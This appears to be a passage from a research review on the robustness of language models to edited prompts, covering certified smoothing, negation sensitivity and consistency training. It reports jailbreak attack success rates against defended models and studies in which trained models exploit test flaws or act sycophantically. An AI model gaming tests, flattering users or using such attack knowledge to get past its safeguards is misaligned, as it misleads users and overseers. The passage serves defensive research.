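On Gemma 2 9B, an automated search for harmful added text succeeded 57.1% of the time against the original model, 19.0% after the basic training and 1.5% after the stronger version. When an attacker could alter the model's input vectors directly, the success rate fell from 95.3% to 75.0% after the basic training and 49.2% after the stronger version. The trained models refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests. These results are good evidence that changing how a model represents instructions can protect it from large additions. Easley and Farquhar did not compare their method with Irpan and colleagues' two methods, or test it on ordinary rewording.

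### When the clean behaviour is already bad

All these methods for added text treat the model's response to the clean prompt as correct. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean request. Without such a filter, training can teach the model to repeat a faulty response on more prompts.

Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using models they trained to misbehave. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the models misbehaved. Each figure covers 20 runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

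| Fault | Hidden-state training | Output training |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad bad behaviour after training on narrow bad examples | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on misleading clues in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The first two faults fell in at least 19 of the 20 runs with either method. Sycophancy fell in only two of the 20 runs with hidden-state training and in seven with output training. The output-training result suggests harm but could be due to chance, as could the results for misleading clues.

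The rise in sycophancy does not contradict the results of Irpan and colleagues, who started with normally trained models. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often gave bad answers to clean prompts too, so training taught them to repeat those answers on wrapped prompts. Africa and Mani think faults that vary from prompt to prompt tend to disappear under consistency training, while stable ones get stronger.

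Ordinary instruction training seems to protect against the rise in sycophancy that consistency training can cause. Across Africa and Mani's consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base Llama 3.1 models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. They recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model for bad behaviour again afterwards.

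## What are the limits of making a model ignore small edits?

Randomised smoothing is a form of voting designed to handle small edits. It takes a vote over many randomly damaged copies of a text, and if the majority is large enough, one can prove that changing a few words would not alter the result. But the proof covers edits that change the task as well as harmless ones, and a model that ignores both will sometimes do the wrong task.

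### A vote with a guarantee

The method comes from image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classified many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returned the most common answer. They proved how far an attacker could alter the image without changing that answer, which improved on the guarantees in two earlier papers. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, removed random pixels instead of adding noise. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted this to text with RanMASK, which masks random words.

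Suppose a text has L words, and each copy keeps k of them at random and masks the rest. If someone edits d words, a copy avoids every edit when all k of its words come from the L − d unedited ones:

P(copy avoids every edit) = C(L − d, k) ÷ C(L, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A copy that avoids every edit is identical to the copy that the same mask would produce from the original text, so the model gives the same answer to both. Only the other copies can change their answers. At worst, they all voted for the winning answer before the edit and all abandon it afterwards, so the winner's share of the vote falls by at most

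Δ = 1 − C(L − d, k) ÷ C(L, k)

If the winner starts with more than 50% + Δ of the vote, it still has a majority after the edit. Such a guarantee is called a certificate.

For a 20-word instruction with four words kept, there are 4,845 possible copies. If one word changes, 3,876 copies (80%) omit it, so Δ is 20% and the winner needs more than 70% of the vote. If two words change, 63% of the copies omit both, and the winner needs about 87%. If three words change, 49% omit all three, and the winner would need 101% of the vote, so no certificate is possible.

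The proof works in both directions, so a system that receives only a damaged instruction can count the votes for that version. If the winner's share is high enough, the clean instruction would have given the same answer. A vote over five rewrites doesn't guarantee this, because all five may share a mistake. The proof counts any replaced word as one edit, whether "clahsify" replaces "classify" or "emotion" replaces "sentiment". However, the certificate shows only that the answer would be the same, not that it is right, and it doesn't cover added or deleted words, which change L.

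### The price of masking

Keeping fewer words makes the vote resistant to more edits but leaves the model less to read. These are the shares of the vote that the winner must exceed for a 20-word instruction:

| Words kept | One edited word | Two edited words | Three edited words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 78% |
| 4 | 70% | 87% | impossible |
| 8 | 90% | impossible | impossible |

For one edited word, Δ is k/L, so even the weakest certificate requires masking more than half the words. A short instruction with that many words masked may no longer state the task. Suppose only three of the 20 words identify the task, such as "sentiment", "positive" and "negative". With four words kept, 49% of the copies contain none of the three, by the same calculation as for three edits. If the model guesses on those copies and is always right on the rest, the right answer gets about 75% of the vote,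 which is enough to certify against one edited word but not two.

The number of word changes RanMASK can withstand depends on the task. On AG News, where the task is to identify the topic of a news article, Zeng and colleagues could mask 90% of the words and still classify 91.1% of articles correctly. They certified more than half of the articles against any change to five words. On film reviews, where the task is to identify sentiment, they could certify at least half the texts against changes to two words at most. This required masking at least 70% of each review, which lowered accuracy from 92.4% to about 83%. With 90% masked, accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than guessing. Many words in an article indicate its topic, but the sentiment of a review may depend on one or two. A short instruction is probably more like a review in this respect. The network in these experiments was also trained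 on masked text, and a general language model may not have been trained on text masked in this way.

The certified figures are somewhat overstated. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by an estimate of how often the copies containing edited words originally voted for the winner. For a 43-word article with four words kept and five edited, this lowers the share of votes the winner needs from 90% to 84%. But the estimate is an average over randomly chosen words, and an attacker could choose the words that mattered most. Only the bound that omits this factor, used by Levine and Feizi, is strict.

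Masking also takes far more computation than an ordinary vote. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 masked copies of each input to choose an answer and 5,000 more to certify it. Doing the same for the 1,800 film reviews in the 2025 comparison would take about 11 million runs, compared with 9,000 for a vote over five instructions.

### Certificates since RanMASK

Smoothing works better if a model first fills in the masked words, as Alpaca does in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*. The proof still holds because identical masked copies go through the same repair. When DeepWordBug altered up to 10% of the words in film reviews, accuracy was 52.0% without a defence, 52.5% with RanMASK and 64.5% with the masked words filled in. On AG News, the figures were 58.5%, 58.0% and 70.0%. Combining repair with a vote helped against misspellings, at least on these two datasets.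 When most of the words are masked, however, the model may fill the gaps with words that change the meaning. In that case, the method deletes the masks without filling the gaps, which worked much better at high mask rates according to *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024).

Later methods cover more kinds of edit or try to keep more of the meaning. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended certificates from replaced words to reordered, inserted and deleted ones, using a different kind of random noise for each. Its certified accuracy averaged 81.7% over three datasets, but it adds the noise to the model's word vectors, which users of a closed model cannot access. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to systems that rank documents.

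Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *CluCERT* that masking destroys too much meaning and that nobody checks the words a model fills in. They first use a language model to remove the less informative words, then replace some of the remaining words with synonyms. A text-embedding model groups the resulting versions by meaning, and only the largest group counts in the vote. They report stronger certificates with less computation than earlier methods, including on mathematics problems.

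The CluCERT certificate applies to the shortened text, not the text the user wrote. Changing one word of the original could alter which words the language model removes, so one edit might become several. The largest group may also have the wrong meaning, particularly if the embeddings don't reflect a word such as "not".

### Small edits that change the task

A certificate covers every possible replacement for a word, including one that changes the task. Suppose a 20-word instruction tells a model to flag invoices more than 30 days old, and the user changes "30" to "90". An invoice from 60 days ago should no longer be flagged. But if more than 70% of the votes were to flag it before the change, with four words kept in each copy, the certificate guarantees that the model will still flag it, which is now wrong. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" changes two words, so a share above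 87% would guarantee the same failure. The masking certificate doesn't cover a dropped "not", but a certificate for deletions, such as the one in Text-CRS, can.

Representation alignment carries a similar risk when its training pairs differ in meaning. Training on a pair such as "the answer" and "the address", one of TextFooler's swaps, teaches the model to treat two different tasks as one. Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether their aligned models still responded to edits that should change the output.

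A rewriting step can also remove a change that the user intended. A user might ask for favourable reviews to be labelled "negative", for example to test another system. A model prompted to undo attacks might mistake this for an attack and "repair" the instruction, which would reverse every label. A vote over five such repairs would probably produce the same wrong labels.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two opposite failures. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the right answer has not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the right answer has changed. Most robustness tests, including PDR, measure only excessive sensitivity.

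Avoiding one of the two failures makes the other harder to avoid when robustness means ignoring every change below a certain size. For almost any simple measure of size, some harmless changes are larger than some that alter the right answer. A limit high enough to cover those harmless changes therefore also makes the model ignore the smaller changes that matter, while with a lower limit the model may still fail on the harmless ones. A measure that always ranked changes correctly would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the task, because it would make it possible to classify any input by finding the nearest labelled example.

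Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. One network had a certificate for 87% of the test images, which guaranteed that it would give the correct original label however an attacker changed the pixels within a set limit. The researchers stayed within that limit but tried to turn each digit into a different one. On 100 images altered by a program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The certificate was mathematically correct, but its limit allowed changes that turned one digit into another.

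### Embeddings often miss a "not"

The same mismatch exists in text. Dropping "not" changes one word but may reverse the task, while a harmless paraphrase can change nearly every word. Embedding similarity does not reliably distinguish these edits. Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*. Eight of nine embedding models rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated them equally. One model gave the negation a similarity score of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

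The example is typical of looser paraphrases but not of the closest ones. The models placed the negation closer than the other sentence in about 52% of the pairs that people rated between 0.6 and 0.8 for similarity, and in about 23% of those rated above 0.8.

The claim about subtle edits rests on embedding similarity. Agrawal and colleagues used a different embedding model from the ones in Cao's example, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a negated instruction could plausibly score as high as their misspelt ones. A defence that treats high similarity as a sign of the same meaning would then ignore the negation as well as the misspelling.

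### Do current models notice small changes of meaning?

Language models already ignore many small edits that should change their answers. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, altered 50 well-known programming problems and ran the models' programs on the original tests. In one experiment they reversed key words, for example by changing "max" to "min", so a program that passed the original tests had probably solved the original problem. When the original function name was kept, 46% of the programs still passed.

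The remaining 54% failed the old tests, but they did not necessarily solve the new problem. The models already failed about 8% to 15% of the old tests before any edit. The figure also covers up to ten successive edits per problem.

Ismailov and Asanova also deleted a tenth of the remaining words at a time, up to ten times, which removes about 65% of the text, although they describe it as 90%. The models still passed about 85% of the time. Replacing the function name with a neutral one reduced this to 65%, and the pass rate for reversed words from 46% to 34%. The models were evidently relying on the name, and perhaps on their memory of famous problems, more than on the description. Some apparent robustness to damaged prompts may therefore come from models not using the prompt much.

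The problem persists in models from 2026. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, added "not" or a similar expression to questions that each model had answered correctly. If asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model should name somewhere other than Madrid. These are some of their results:

| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
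| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

Such questions are unusual, and a model might reasonably take the "not" for a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but most people who type such a question by accident would want "Madrid". A model cannot both correct every apparent mistake and follow every unusual request as written.

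The models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them. Yoon and colleagues traced the computation in four open models and found that "not" suppresses the original answer and promotes another of the same type, such as a different city. The suppression may be too weak when the original answer has strong support. Confident answers are also likely to win large majorities in a vote over masked copies, so a model may be most likely to miss a "not" on the answers that are easiest to certify.

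### Teaching a model which small edits matter

CoIN's negative examples partly address this problem by training the model to notice a change in the item that reverses the answer. But CoIN includes no negatives whose instruction is nearly identical but asks for something else, and CoIPO's negatives come from unrelated tasks, which are easy to tell apart.

A more complete method would also keep the item the same and change one important word in the instruction. For "flag invoices over 30 days old", the positive partner would be a rewording and the negative would be "flag invoices over 90 days old", with an item for which the two instructions require different answers. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does something similar, using sets of three sentences written by a language model to make text encoders more sensitive to negation. Yoon and colleagues train language models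 to change their preferred answer when a question contains "not", and require a larger change when the original answer was more confident. This reduced the failures with less harm to general ability than standard fine-tuning. Neither method was a defence against misspelt instructions, so it is unclear whether one model can learn both to ignore misspellings and to notice changes in meaning without getting worse at either.

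Another option is to exempt labels, numbers and negations from masking and rewriting, so that every copy keeps the words that state the task. If a 20-word instruction has three protected words and each copy keeps four of the other 17, certifying against one edit requires about 74% of the vote instead of 70%. The certificate would not cover the protected words, so a typo in one of them could still do harm. Agrawal and colleagues' tests have a similar gap, because their search could not alter the labels.

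### Accidents and attackers

Accidental mistakes do not depend on the defence, because a person who types "clasify" has not tested which misspellings the repair step fails to correct. For accidents, the useful measure is average accuracy over the mistakes people really make, so a defence can be worthwhile even if some rare edit defeats it.

Random edits can also shift a model's internal outputs in a consistent direction, according to *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026). Averaging over more randomly edited copies does not remove this shift. The paper's method estimates the shift and corrects for it without retraining or labelled examples. The correction recovered much of the lost performance and increased the number of examples that could be certified.

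An attacker who knows the defence can keep trying edits until one works. Good results against existing attacks are therefore weak evidence of security. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked effective. A certificate holds against any attack, but only up to a set number of edited words.

Voting can also make a defence look stronger than it is. A near-unanimous vote hides the small drops in the model's score that guide attacks such as DeepWordBug and TextFooler. Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK on AG News with only 5% of the words masked, which gives almost no certified protection. Under TextFooler, accuracy was 68.6% with a majority vote but 13.2% when they averaged the scores. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a model with random masking became easier to attack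 as it averaged over more masked copies of the input, and concluded that the masking had mostly confused the attack.

Voting over instructions probably hides less from an attacker, because the attacker's search measures accuracy over many items and any change in the result for one item can reveal progress. Anyone who can edit a fixed instruction may also be able to replace it completely, in which case a guarantee against one or two changed words offers little protection.
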